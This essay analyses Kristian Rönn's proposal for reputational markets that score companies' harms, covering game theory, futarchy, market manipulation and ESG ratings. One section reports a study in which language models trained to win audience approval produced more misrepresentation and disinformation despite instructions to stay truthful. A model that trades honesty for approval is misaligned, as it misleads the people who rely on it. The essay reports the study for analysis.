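# Kristian Rönn's reputational markets: a proposal to make cooperation pay

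## The problem Rönn wants to solve, and why he turns to reputation

In *The Darwinian Trap* (Penguin Random House, September 2024), the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn proposes reputational markets as a way to reward responsible conduct. Forecasters would bet on how much good or harm a particular company or state will do, and the market would combine their bets into a single public score. If anyone kept trading with a low scorer, their own score would fall too, so suppliers and investors would have a reason to stay away.

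Rönn worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre for global catastrophic risks, then co-founded the carbon-accounting firm Normative. He now runs Lucid Computing, which develops tools for tracking where AI chips are. He told Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Darwinian Demons* (2025) that he never thought climate change was the most important problem in itself. He thought global coordination was, and climate was the field where governments had begun to attempt it.

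### The trap

Suppose two fishing firms share one stock of cod, and each can either keep to a quota or overfish. Keeping to the quota costs a firm $1 million a year in lost catch but leaves fish worth $3 million a year to the other firm. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, relative to what it earns when both overfish.

| | Firm B keeps to the quota | Firm B overfishes |
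|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps to the quota** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −1, B: 3 |
| **Firm A overfishes** | A: 3, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B keeps to the quota, A earns 2 by doing the same and 3 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A earns −1 by keeping to the quota and 0 by overfishing. Overfishing therefore earns A 1 more whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both overfish and earn 0, although they could each have earned 2 by keeping to the quota. Rönn also uses a fishery as an example, the collapsed Grand Banks cod fishery, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first part of the book summary he posted on the forum LessWrong. He calls the result an inefficient Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone, though both could by changing together.

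The figures follow a standard matrix published with the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006). A cooperator bears a cost *c* so that its partner receives a benefit *b*; here *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Overfishing beats restraint by *c* whatever the other party does, so any penalty on overfishing larger than *c* makes keeping to the quota the better choice. Rönn's proposal would, in effect, impose that penalty through the loss of suppliers and funding.

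With many firms instead of two, the trap threatens the cooperators' survival. Suppose a share *x* of the population cooperates and partners meet at random. A cooperator then earns *bx* − *c* on average and a defector earns *bx*, so defectors earn *c* more whatever the value of *x*. *Human cooperation* (2013), a review that Nowak co-wrote, concludes that selection reduces the number of cooperators until only defectors remain, unless some other mechanism intervenes. A profile of Nowak in The New York Times (2007) describes a simple case in bacteria. Some species release enzymes that break down food for every microbe nearby, and a microbe that stops making the enzyme saves energy and still eats.

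Investors put pressure on companies much as the threat of starvation does on living things. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, Rönn describes this pressure from his own time as a chief executive. The board pushes the executive for revenue, the board's investors push the board, and those investors answer to investors of their own. An executive who refuses to comply is replaced by someone who will.

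### Moloch, demons and a mining town

The blogger Scott Alexander gave this kind of situation its best-known name, "Moloch", in his July 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, Mark Liberman traces the name through Alexander to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and from there to the god of the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it, and "Moloch" is a deliberately fictional answer. Picturing the system as a person with a will makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge.

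One early reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, attributes the pessimism to an assumption of complete selfishness, and suggests that even 95 per cent selfishness would let niceness win. That depends on the payoffs. Suppose a fishing firm gives 95 per cent of the weight to its own profit and 5 per cent to its rival's. If restraint loses the firm 1 and gains its rival 3, the firm weighs a loss of 0.95 against a gain of 0.15, so it still overfishes. It would hold back only if its rival gained more than nineteen times what it lost.

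Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards an agent for harming others or its surroundings. He lists Moloch, multipolar traps, races to the bottom and the tragedy of the commons as alternative terms. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he coined his own because he wanted a more descriptive term that put the evolutionary origin up front. While he was writing the book, Liv Boeree gave a TED talk that made "Moloch" more familiar, and he said he would probably lean towards that word if he rewrote the book today, because he sees no use in having people use different words for the same thing.

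The terms differ slightly in scope, though. A predator is one of Rönn's standard demons, but no bargain between a predator and its prey would suit both. His opening example, the town of Picher in Oklahoma, is a less clear case. As he tells it, a mine opened there early in the twentieth century, brought jobs and wealth, and made Picher one of the fastest-growing towns in the United States. The mine also piled toxic waste close to the houses. Children played on the piles, people breathed the dust, and residents began to die. Picher is now a ghost town where nobody is allowed to live. Rönn argues that the executives weren't evil and meant no harm, and that the damage resulted from running the mine for profit.

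The mining in Picher harmed the townspeople, whereas the overfishing firms harm themselves. Each fishing firm would therefore gladly sign an agreement that bound them both, but rival mining companies could have lived with each other's waste. A pact among competitors does nothing for a town like Picher. A score that counts harm to anybody would at least include the harm to the townspeople.

Some readers have doubted the Darwinian part of Rönn's argument. One LessWrong commenter asked whether he meant evolution only as an analogy, since nobody explains the business cycle by the frequency of genes. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg said more precisely that evolutionary reasoning needs something that gets copied, variation among the copies, and a filter that lets some survive. Rönn answered that companies copy each other's strategies, such as social media's pay-per-click business model. That is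 plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Two firms that never copied anyone would still be stuck in the situation shown in the table above. The evolutionary account supports the further claim that restrained firms tend to disappear over time.

### Competition and honesty in language models

Batu El and James Zou have measured something like a Darwinian demon in software. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate twenty people, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. They tested the trained models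 on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to check the output for false or harmful content.

After training on the audience's reasons, Llama's pitches had a win rate of about 56 per cent against the untrained version's, where 50 would be a tie. Human judges also favoured the trained model's pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925. Misrepresentation in those pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. With the same method, Qwen's social-media posts gained 7.5 points, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten pairings of model and behaviour, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

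The abstract reports these changes as relative increases (188.6 per cent for Qwen's disinformation), which sound larger than they are because most of the starting rates were so low. For elections, it also pairs a gain in votes from Llama with increases in harm from Qwen. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent while its win rate changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. El and Zou give decent evidence that training for an audience's approval tends to make a model less truthful. It is less clear whether the untruths won the contests, and El and Zou didn't measure whether all the competitors end up worse off, which a trap also requires.

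### From five mechanisms to two

If selection favours defectors by default, the cooperation that exists in nature needs explaining. Nowak's five rules are five ways in which it can arise:

- Kin selection, in which individuals help their genetic relatives, as a bee dies for its hive.
- Direct reciprocity, in which the same two parties meet repeatedly and return each other's help.
- Network reciprocity, in which cooperators cluster together and so do better than the defectors around them.
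- Indirect reciprocity, in which a party that has helped others earns a good reputation and is more likely to receive help.
- Group selection, also called multi-level selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of defectors.

In the third part of his LessWrong summary, Rönn asks which of the five mechanisms could work for the whole world. He sets aside three because kin selection works only within families, direct reciprocity only between individuals, and network reciprocity only within small groups. He sees the other two as opposite ends of a spectrum. Multi-level selection becomes central force, with a dominant global power that makes rules and punishes those who break them. Indirect reciprocity becomes a worldwide reputation system in which everyone else shuns defectors.

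The first of those translations is loose. Group selection requires competition between groups, as *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* explains. Rönn's favourite illustration meets that requirement, since bodies that policed their own cells badly lost out to bodies that did it well. But a single world government would have no rivals. Jim Rutt joked in his interview that he would favour world government once there were at least five worlds, so that people could compare results and move. At this end of the spectrum, Rönn really has enforcement in mind, and the case for or against it has to be made without relying on Nowak.

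Rönn's case against relying on global governance begins with its record. The United Nations cannot police its most powerful members, and he thinks this has reduced it to an advisory body. He also points to the International Criminal Court, a separate institution, which has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. Putin has travelled to countries whose treaty obligations require them to arrest him, but they did not. States are reluctant to give power to international bodies. Rönn's counterexample is the European Union, whose members, about 14 per cent of the world's countries, voluntarily gave up some sovereignty. But they got access to a single market in return, and the UN has never had anything comparable to offer.

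He also worries about a world government that succeeds. A state with the power to stop every dangerous project could become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which Rönn calls totalitarian lock-in. He illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-Tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and a "freedom officer" examines the feed when something looks suspicious and decides what to do. Bostrom meant this as a way of thinking about the trade-off between liberty and safety, as Rönn makes clear. Rönn himself fears that a government whose only goal is preventing catastrophe would sacrifice everything else people care about.

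Still, Rönn doesn't reject central power. He writes that the world needs both kinds of mechanism, and he has spent time supporting the EU's AI Act, the UN's Global Digital Compact and the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047. When Rutt suggested that states could agree to let anyone inspect anything outside private homes, Rönn liked the idea but expected states to cheat over time unless someone could force them to stay open. Rutt proposed that all the other states cut off trade with the cheat at once, and Rönn replied that this is essentially indirect reciprocity.

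### Does ruling out three mechanisms leave reputation standing?

An argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete and one of them is right. Nowak's list isn't complete. Researchers have since studied many other supports for cooperation, and *The effect of asymmetric reproductive ability on the evolution of cooperation* mentions punishment, reward and memory among them. There is also no guarantee that anything on the list works for a whole planet. In *Human cooperation*, Nowak and his co-author define a mechanism as a structure that "can" cause selection to favour cooperation, which means it may also fail to do so.

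In the second part of his summary, Rönn describes a history of life in which each new level of organisation, from molecules to tribes, developed a way to suppress its defectors. He warns against taking comfort from this history, because if any level had failed, we would not be here to write it. The last row of his table covers today's global arms races, and he has put a question mark there under "cooperative adaptation".

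Rönn also tests whether three of the mechanisms work at scale, but he barely applies that test to reputation, the one he prefers. He has good reason to drop kin selection, since people plainly cooperate far beyond their families. Direct reciprocity is harder to dismiss. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in the fishing table, on simple networks. Direct reciprocity beat the reputation-based strategies even in larger populations, as long as the agents had unlimited memory. Companies keep contracts and accounts, and the big ones deal with the same few suppliers for decades, so limited memory shouldn't be much of a problem for them.

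Reputation did sustain cooperation in the simulations when direct reciprocity was missing or memory was faulty. But the most successful form relied on closed triads, in which all three parties deal with one another, and it outperformed reputation built on information from any source. A worldwide public score is very different from a closed triad. Still, I would not read the result as a refutation of Rönn's proposal, because the simulated agents are simple and Righi and Takács did not give them a published score with money staked on its accuracy.

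The simulations leave out the work of finding out who has done what. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (2005), a review by Nowak and Karl Sigmund, connects this kind of cooperation with moral judgement and "ever-increasing cognitive demands". People in a village meet those demands by gossiping. A Dutch maker of chip-printing machines cannot rely on gossip to learn how a customer's customer behaves, let alone to guess what harm that company might do next year. Somebody has to produce reputations before they can govern behaviour among strangers, and Rönn gives that job to the forecasters.

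## How forecasts and surveys would produce a score

Rönn's design adapts futarchy, an untried form of government that the economist Robin Hanson sets out in *Futarchy*. Hanson thinks countries often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, even though some people knew enough beforehand to object. His slogan for futarchy is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP with health, leisure and the environment added. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a policy would become law if the bets clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. Hanson told Clearer Thinking that he wants to change how governments gather information, but not how they judge values.

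Speculators would trade two sets of bets, one on welfare if a policy passes and one on welfare if it fails. After the decision, the exchange would cancel the bets whose condition wasn't met and return the stakes. The gap between the two prices would be the policy's estimated effect on welfare.

Rönn keeps the split between values and beliefs. But his forecasters bet on a company or state instead of a policy, a survey of the market's participants replaces the elected representatives, and the result is a public score instead of a law. He also drops the comparison with what would happen otherwise. His sample bets cover how much a company will emit, but not how much would be emitted without it. If an oil company closed a field and a rival opened one just like it, the first company's score would improve even though total emissions would not fall.

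Rönn sums up the scheme in three "principles of value-alignment": establish which outcomes people value, predict which actions might bring them about, and reward those actions. The first two principles produce the score. The reward depends on suppliers and investors caring about it.

### From a survey to a number

People who join a reputational market would start with a survey of their intrinsic values, the things they value for their own sake, because Rönn thinks other things matter only through their effects on these. He said at the COP28 climate conference in 2023 that he didn't care about carbon emissions, meaning that they matter only for what they do to living beings. Otherwise, he argued, we would worry about Venus too. As an example of a values survey, he cites one that Spencer Greenberg ran with more than 2,100 people, in which 37 per cent rated personal agency as very important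 and 19 per cent gave high importance to reducing global suffering, which came fifteenth.

Participants would then propose ways to measure each value, such as the Freedom House Index for freedom. Rönn wants several metrics per value because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it. If reported health were the only metric for well-being, a company could push people to overstate their health. Faking healthcare access, anonymous mental-health surveys, life expectancy and disease rates all at once would be harder. But these metrics describe whole populations, and the bets concern one company. Someone would have to model how much an oil company, for example, contributed to a country's life expectancy, and the company would have a stake in how that model was built.

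Forecasters next bet on a company's effects, which Rönn illustrates with a made-up company, BigOil Inc. They might see a 5 per cent chance that it emits more than 5 million tonnes of CO2 in a year, and a 90 per cent chance that it emits at least 0.01 million. Multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected value, which Rönn puts at 0.3 million tonnes. He does the same for the healthy years of life that people lose to the company's pollution and gets 1,053. Finally, he multiplies each forecast by its weight in the collective value function, the set of weights drawn from the surveys.

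| Outcome | Forecast | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions | 0.3 million tonnes | 0.05 per million tonnes | 0.0150 |
| Healthy life lost | 1.053 thousand years | 0.10 per thousand years | 0.1053 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1203** |

This total measures harm, so a higher number is worse, but elsewhere Rönn treats a low score as bad. A finished version would have to reverse the sign and also count the good BigOil does.

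The total also depends on the units. If Rönn had counted healthy life in single years and kept the 10 per cent weight, that row would contribute 105.3 instead of 0.1053, and carbon would hardly affect the total. The weights therefore have to work as exchange rates between units, not just as percentages of importance. Rönn's weights imply that one year of healthy life is worth 2,000 tonnes of CO2. A survey that asks people how important health and nature are to them doesn't provide such a rate.

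The score also depends on a company's size. A company ten times as big as BigOil with identical practices would score 1.203, and BigOil could halve its score by splitting in two. Dividing the score by output would allow a fair comparison between oil companies, but it would work badly for catastrophes. If a large laboratory and a small one were equally likely to start a pandemic, the large one would look safer because it sold more.

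In the BigOil example, a 5 per cent chance of more than 5 million tonnes adds at least 0.25 million tonnes to the expected value, so over four-fifths of the carbon forecast comes from an outcome that traders consider unlikely. If they put that chance at 8 per cent instead, the forecast would rise by about half. Betting markets are also weaker at pricing unlikely outcomes. Hanson, who is enthusiastic about these markets, accepts that they seem to misprice long shots when trading is expensive.

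### Settling the bets

To resolve a bet, someone has to decide what happened and who gets paid. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt asked how anyone could settle a bet that OpenAI's models would lead to a terrorist attack. One could define an attack by a number of deaths, but the attackers might have used a competitor's model, or OpenAI's might have played only a tiny part.

Rönn replied that the police might seize a computer and find a chat log in which the model explained how to make a bomb. He agreed that proving causation is hard in general, and said that prediction markets already face this problem and that good practice would have to develop over time. He also suggested side bets on questions such as who caused an event or which suppliers a company uses, which could help trace responsibility along a supply chain.

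Side bets would help forecasters say what they think about causation, but they wouldn't settle it, because someone would have to resolve each side bet too. A court, an auditor or a panel would have to do this, and the scheme would be only as trustworthy as that body. This conflicts with an idea Rönn likes, that no central body would decide what is true.

The company itself often holds the evidence, and BigOil might never publish the data that would reveal its emissions. Rönn would let participants vote on which missing information would most change their forecasts, such as an audited greenhouse-gas report or the capacity of the drilling equipment. If BigOil published one of these items, its score would rise temporarily, by an amount based on the votes. If it published nothing, its score would fall, and the penalty would grow as the resolution date approached.

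That gives honest companies a good reason to publish. But a company with something bad to hide will stay silent if the truth would lower its score by 0.05 points and silence would lower it by at most 0.03. The penalty for silence therefore has to exceed the loss from revealing the worst thing a company could plausibly be hiding, and a penalty that large would also fall on companies with legitimate secrets.

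Rutt improvised a variant in which people would also bet on whether BP would release the data. If BP didn't, the exchange would refund the main bets, much as in Hanson's called-off bets, and the odds of disclosure could still feed into the score. But with refunds, a forecaster who spends a month investigating a secretive company earns nothing if the company stays secretive, so forecasters would do best to study companies that are already open.

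### Weights that no bet can correct

Rutt's other objection concerned the weights. He asked how many demerits a company should get for selling face-recognition software to China, compared with running a 1% risk each year of creating a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense. Forecasters can estimate the size of each danger, but they can't bet on how much it matters.

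Rönn expects contradictions here and mentions two results from the theory of collective choice. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions without making one person a dictator. Suppose Ana ranks health above nature above freedom, Ben ranks nature above freedom above health, and Carl ranks freedom above health above nature. A majority then prefers health to nature, nature to freedom, and freedom to health, so the group has no top priority. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox is that giving people the final say over some private matters can conflict with choosing what everybody prefers.

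Rönn suggested asking participants which bets' outcomes they value more, and deriving weights from their rankings. He compared this to health economics, where researchers ask how many years of full health someone would consider as good as ten years of blindness. If the answer is eight, a year of blindness gets a weight of 0.8. Such questions are a better model than a survey of importance, because they yield the exchange rates that the BigOil calculation needs. Averaging the answers also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies to rankings. But averaging rewards exaggeration, because someone who cares slightly more about nature than health can pull the average furthest by claiming to care only about nature.

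Rönn would also like several markets to compete, and he would take it as a sign of health if their scores converged as bookmakers' odds on a football match do. Rutt pointed out that bookmakers' odds converge because people can profit when they differ. Suppose one bookmaker charges 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Arsenal win, and another charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they don't. Anyone can buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar, and people will keep doing so until the pair costs a dollar. No such trade exists when one market weights carbon at 5 per cent and another at 20, because no event will ever prove either weight wrong.

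Rönn accepted this, and said that on values one would to some degree have to trust the wisdom of crowds. That answer is weak, because crowds estimate the weight of an ox well only when individual errors cancel out around the true weight, and it is at best disputed whether questions of value have a true answer. Voting is still a defensible way to decide how to weight different values because it is fair, but its fairness depends heavily on who votes. Rönn describes the survey results as humanity's collective value function, but the respondents would be people who signed up to a betting site.

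### Who would pay for the forecasts?

Forecasting a company's harm takes work, but anyone can use a public score without contributing. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, describes the same problem in consumer reviews. Writing a review takes effort and the benefit goes to strangers, so too few people write them, and those who do tend to have had very good or very bad experiences. Some also misreport, for money or to look good. Reviews therefore build up slowly and mislead. Arbel cites one comparison in which online ratings had an average correlation of only 0.18 with the scores of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and about a third of the correlations were negative.

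A prediction market has one advantage, which is that it pays people who turn out to be right. But the winners' money comes from the losers. Election markets attract partisans and gamblers who are willing to lose money. Few people would bet for fun on how many healthy years of life are lost because of a mid-sized chemical company, and without their money an expert has nothing to win. Somebody would have to subsidise thousands of these markets. A large pension fund might do so for its own use, but it would then have a strong influence over which questions the markets cover.

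### Manipulation by the companies being scored

Economists have long argued that a company couldn't raise a bad score for long by betting on itself, because traders who know the price is wrong can profit by betting against it. The attempt may even make the market more accurate by giving informed traders more reason to trade.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation on Manifold, a site where users mostly bet for charity and status. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders pushed prices part of the way back, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up with a currency that users could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar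 results. An earlier experimenter placed bets at racetracks and cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and the effect had vanished within about 20 minutes.

One likely reason is that traders treat the price as evidence, so a false price changes what they believe. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity or a duplicate on another site that offered an outside estimate. Reputational markets would often have none of these. A market on BigOil's emissions might attract many traders, but a market on the injury rate at one of its suppliers wouldn't.

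Manipulating a forecast also costs less on average than the amount bet. Manifold's pricing program holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two constant. With *y* yes shares and *n* no shares in stock, the price of a yes share is *n*/(*n* + *y*). If the program holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50 per cent, and a bettor who spends about 106 units on yes shares gets 201 of them and moves the price to 55 per cent. If the true chance is 50 per cent, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is about 5 units. A five-point push could nearly erase the 5 per cent chance of a very dirty year that accounted for most of BigOil's carbon forecast.

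Moving the odds on a real-money market takes larger sums. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, a large betting site, with news coverage from 2024 and 2025. They divided the dollar volume of trading that accompanies a five-point move by the chance that journalists then quote the market's odds. The result was roughly $0.7–1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists quote the cheaper-to-move markets less often. This figure describes ordinary trading and isn't evidence of manipulation. But a reputational market would publish its own score, so a manipulator wouldn't need journalists to quote it and could spend less. Even a million dollars would be a small expense for an oil major whose suppliers might leave.

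Large bets are hard to police because a bet alone doesn't show why someone placed it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a French national who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the bettor may simply have been acting on a correct forecast.

A company could also tamper with the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short Polymarket bets on asset prices, where some traders bought or sold the asset itself just before the deadline to win their bets. After Polymarket began settling on an average price over time, the manipulation fell sharply. BigOil could similarly delay a polluting job until January, though measuring over several years would make that less effective. The survey is the easiest part to manipulate, because BigOil's employees could sign up and give carbon a weight of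 zero without risking any money, as they would have to do to move a market price.

### Bets on extinction

Rönn's book is largely about threats to humanity's survival, and bets on those threats work worst. Nobody will ever collect on a ticket that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2035, so it is worth nothing to a buyer, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The opposite ticket pays as long as anyone survives to collect. The market price will therefore imply almost no risk, whatever the traders believe. Bets on catastrophes that would only close the exchange or make money worthless have a milder version of the same bias.

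Two kinds of bet could partly get around this. A pessimist could take $100 now and promise to repay $200 in 2035 if people are still around. Ignoring interest, that is a fair deal if the chance of survival is one half. But the lender has to trust the pessimist to repay, which is hard to arrange on an anonymous exchange. Forecasters could instead bet on lesser events that tend to come before a disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a failed safety test. People can settle and collect on those bets, but experts would then have to judge how much a leak raises the chance of extinction, with no market to check their judgement.

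### Would the score do better than ESG ratings?

Investors already buy similar scores, called ESG ratings, which grade a company's environmental, social and governance record. Rönn considers these ratings a failure. He complains that they give more weight to policies and promises than to results, so that Tesla can score below Shell. They also differ between agencies. By his figures, ratings of the same companies have an average correlation of 54 per cent, with some pairs as low as 13.9 per cent, whereas credit ratings correlate at 94 to 96 per cent.

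Rönn's average is right. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.54. The other figures come from CFA Institute's *ESG Ratings* (2021), a blog analysis of about 400 companies. The 13.9 per cent there is a poor comparison, because it sets S&P's overall ESG rating against an ISS score that covers only governance. Among the three comprehensive ratings in that table, the correlations are about 35, 36 and 65 per cent. For credit ratings, Berg and colleagues give 99 per cent, from a rough calculation in a footnote. So ESG ratings do agree much less than credit ratings, as Rönn says, though the gap is a little smaller at the low end.

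Rönn blames arbitrary weights for the disagreement between ESG ratings. He writes that Refinitiv might give greenhouse-gas emissions a weight of 0.002 and Sustainalytics 0.048, which is 24 times as much. Those numbers match estimates that Berg and colleagues worked out from the finished ratings. Their estimate for Refinitiv was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the same table lists a Refinitiv weight of 0.047 for greenhouse-gas policies.

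Differences in weights explain very little of the disagreement between agencies. Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and attributed 6 per cent of the disagreement to weights, 38 per cent to scope and 56 per cent to measurement. Scope differs when one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it. Measurement differs when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Agencies disagreed even about public facts. Their data on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of just 0.59.

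A survey that gave every ESG rating agency the same weights would remove very little of the disagreement between their ratings. Agreeing on a list of outcomes would also remove disagreement about what to rate. The betting in Rönn's scheme would help with how to measure each outcome, because a bet has to specify what counts, and a forecaster who gets it wrong loses money, which an ESG analyst doesn't. This is an advantage wherever someone can observe the outcome. But whoever writes the question still chooses whether to measure labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases, and betting doesn't settle which is better.

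Rönn's disclosure penalty would mix up how a company behaves with how much it publishes, a fault that some existing ratings may share. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that rates a company well in one category tends to rate it well in others. One possible cause, they were told, is that some agencies deny a good mark to any company that leaves a question blank, however well it behaves.

Ratings can also converge without becoming more accurate, so convergence is not the sign of health Rönn hopes for. According to ERM's *Rate the Raters* (2025), Moody's has shut down its own ESG scores and now uses MSCI's, so the two agree perfectly, but their agreement adds no information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

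On values, the surveys would mostly reveal disagreement. With Rönn's weights, a coal company that emits 1.5 million tonnes and causes the loss of 400 years of healthy life would score 0.115, slightly better than BigOil's 0.1203. If the two weights were swapped, it would score 0.17, about twice as bad as BigOil's 0.083. A market could publish the separate forecasts and let each investor apply its own weights, which would be more honest than publishing a single total. But two pension funds could then shun different companies based on the same forecasts, and Rönn's plan depends on them shunning the same ones.

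## How a low score would cost a firm its suppliers and funding

BigOil would care about its score only if a bad one cost it money. Rönn therefore adds a contagion rule, under which doing business with a low-scoring firm lowers one's own score. A supplier that kept selling to BigOil would become a less acceptable business partner, and the supplier's bank would then have to decide whether to keep lending to it.

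How far a low score spreads depends on the size of the deduction. If a company took on the full score of its worst partner, one bad borrower would ruin a bank's score, and then the score of everyone who uses that bank. If only a tenth of the effect passed on at each step, BigOil's record would have a tenth of its weight in its supplier's score, a hundredth in the score of the supplier's bank and a thousandth in the scores of the bank's investors, who would hardly notice it.

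### What a supplier would weigh up

Suppose a manufacturer makes $2 million a year in profit by selling pumps to BigOil, and a pension fund lends the manufacturer money. If the manufacturer keeps selling to BigOil, its score will fall and the fund may refuse to renew the loan. Borrowing elsewhere would cost an extra $5 million a year. If the manufacturer puts the chance of losing the loan at 20 per cent, its expected loss is $1 million, so it keeps selling. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is $3 million, so it stops selling to BigOil. The break-even point is 40 per cent, where the expected loss equals the profit.

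The fund has a similar choice. Suppose it earns $1 million a year more on this loan than it could elsewhere. It will give that up only if lending to a company with a falling score would cost it more, perhaps because savers would leave. If the savers don't care, the fund renews the loan. The manufacturer expects this and sells BigOil the pumps, so the score has no effect even though everyone can read it.

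Now suppose the manufacturer has many lenders and customers, and every other company faces the same figures as it does. The manufacturer would lose $5 million a year if all of them shunned it, and proportionally less if only some did. When everyone enforces the rule, a company that sells to BigOil earns $2 million but loses $5 million, so companies have a reason to keep enforcing it. If nobody enforces it, selling costs nothing and no company has a reason to start. Both outcomes are stable. The tipping point is 40 per cent enforcement, where the loss from being shunned equals the $2 million earned. If only a tenth of companies enforced the rule, each would give up $2 million to avoid losing $0.5 million, and would probably stop.

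Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of reputation. Some members of the model's population never help anyone, and others help only those in good standing. Either type can take over the whole population. If recipients gain twice what helpers give up and the rate of mistakes is 2 per cent, about 53 per cent of the population must help only those in good standing before doing so is more successful than never helping.

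Rönn acknowledged this difficulty on The Jim Rutt Show, calling it an "infinite nesting doll situation" in which each company cares about its score only if the next one does. Somebody has to care for their own reasons, and Rutt agreed that finding this anchor would be the hard part. In the pump example, the anchor would have to make up 40 per cent of a company's partners. It could be smaller in practice, because companies' profits from BigOil vary. A company that earned only $0.2 million from BigOil would leave once 4 per cent of its partners enforced the rule, and its departure might lead another company to leave. But the departures would stop once too few partners enforced the rule to make any remaining company leave.

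Universal enforcement is stable even if the score is wrong. If the market wrongly gave a harmless company a low score, suppliers who knew the score was wrong would still have to drop the company, because everyone else would punish them for continuing to supply it.

### How likely others are to know

Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity gives a condition for reputation to sustain cooperation. It assumes a population of cooperators who help everyone except those they know to be defectors. The chance of knowing someone's reputation is *q*, and *b* and *c* are again the benefit and cost of help. A cooperator earns *b* − *c*, while a lone defector earns *b*(1 − *q*) because it gets help only from those who don't know its reputation. Cooperation therefore holds if *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

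In the fishing example, where *b* was 3 and *c* was 1, *q* would have to exceed one third. If restraint brought the other firm only $1.25 million, *q* would have to exceed 0.8. A public score could greatly raise *q*, which is a strength of Rönn's proposal. But if the markets covered only a quarter of companies, *q* could be at most about 0.25, so cooperation would hold only where the benefit was more than four times the cost.

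In this model, anyone who refuses to help a defector saves *c*, but a supplier that refuses a customer loses a sale. This difference also weakens Rönn's case, because a company then needs a stronger reason to punish a defector than knowing the defector's reputation.

### Judging those who refuse

The simplest way to keep score, called image scoring, is based only on whether someone helped. If Ana refuses to help Ben, a known cheat, her reputation suffers as much as if she had refused an honest person. If Carl then refuses to help Ana because of her bad reputation, his reputation suffers too. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later research in which image scoring failed to keep cooperation stable when people sometimes made mistakes.

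The repair is to judge people by whom they helped as well as whether they helped. Kessinger and colleagues compare four norms. All four approve of helping a party in good standing and disapprove of refusing one. They differ over parties in bad standing:

| Norm | Helping a bad party makes you | Refusing a bad party makes you |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
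| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |

If everyone acts on reputation and mistakes occur 2 per cent of the time, their formula gives only about 34 per cent of people in good standing under Scoring or Shunning, compared with more than 90 per cent under Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

Rönn's rule is closest to Stern Judging because it penalises trade with a low scorer and spares those who refuse. This research supports that choice, since Stern Judging usually won when groups with different norms competed for members in the model, even when only a minority followed it at first.

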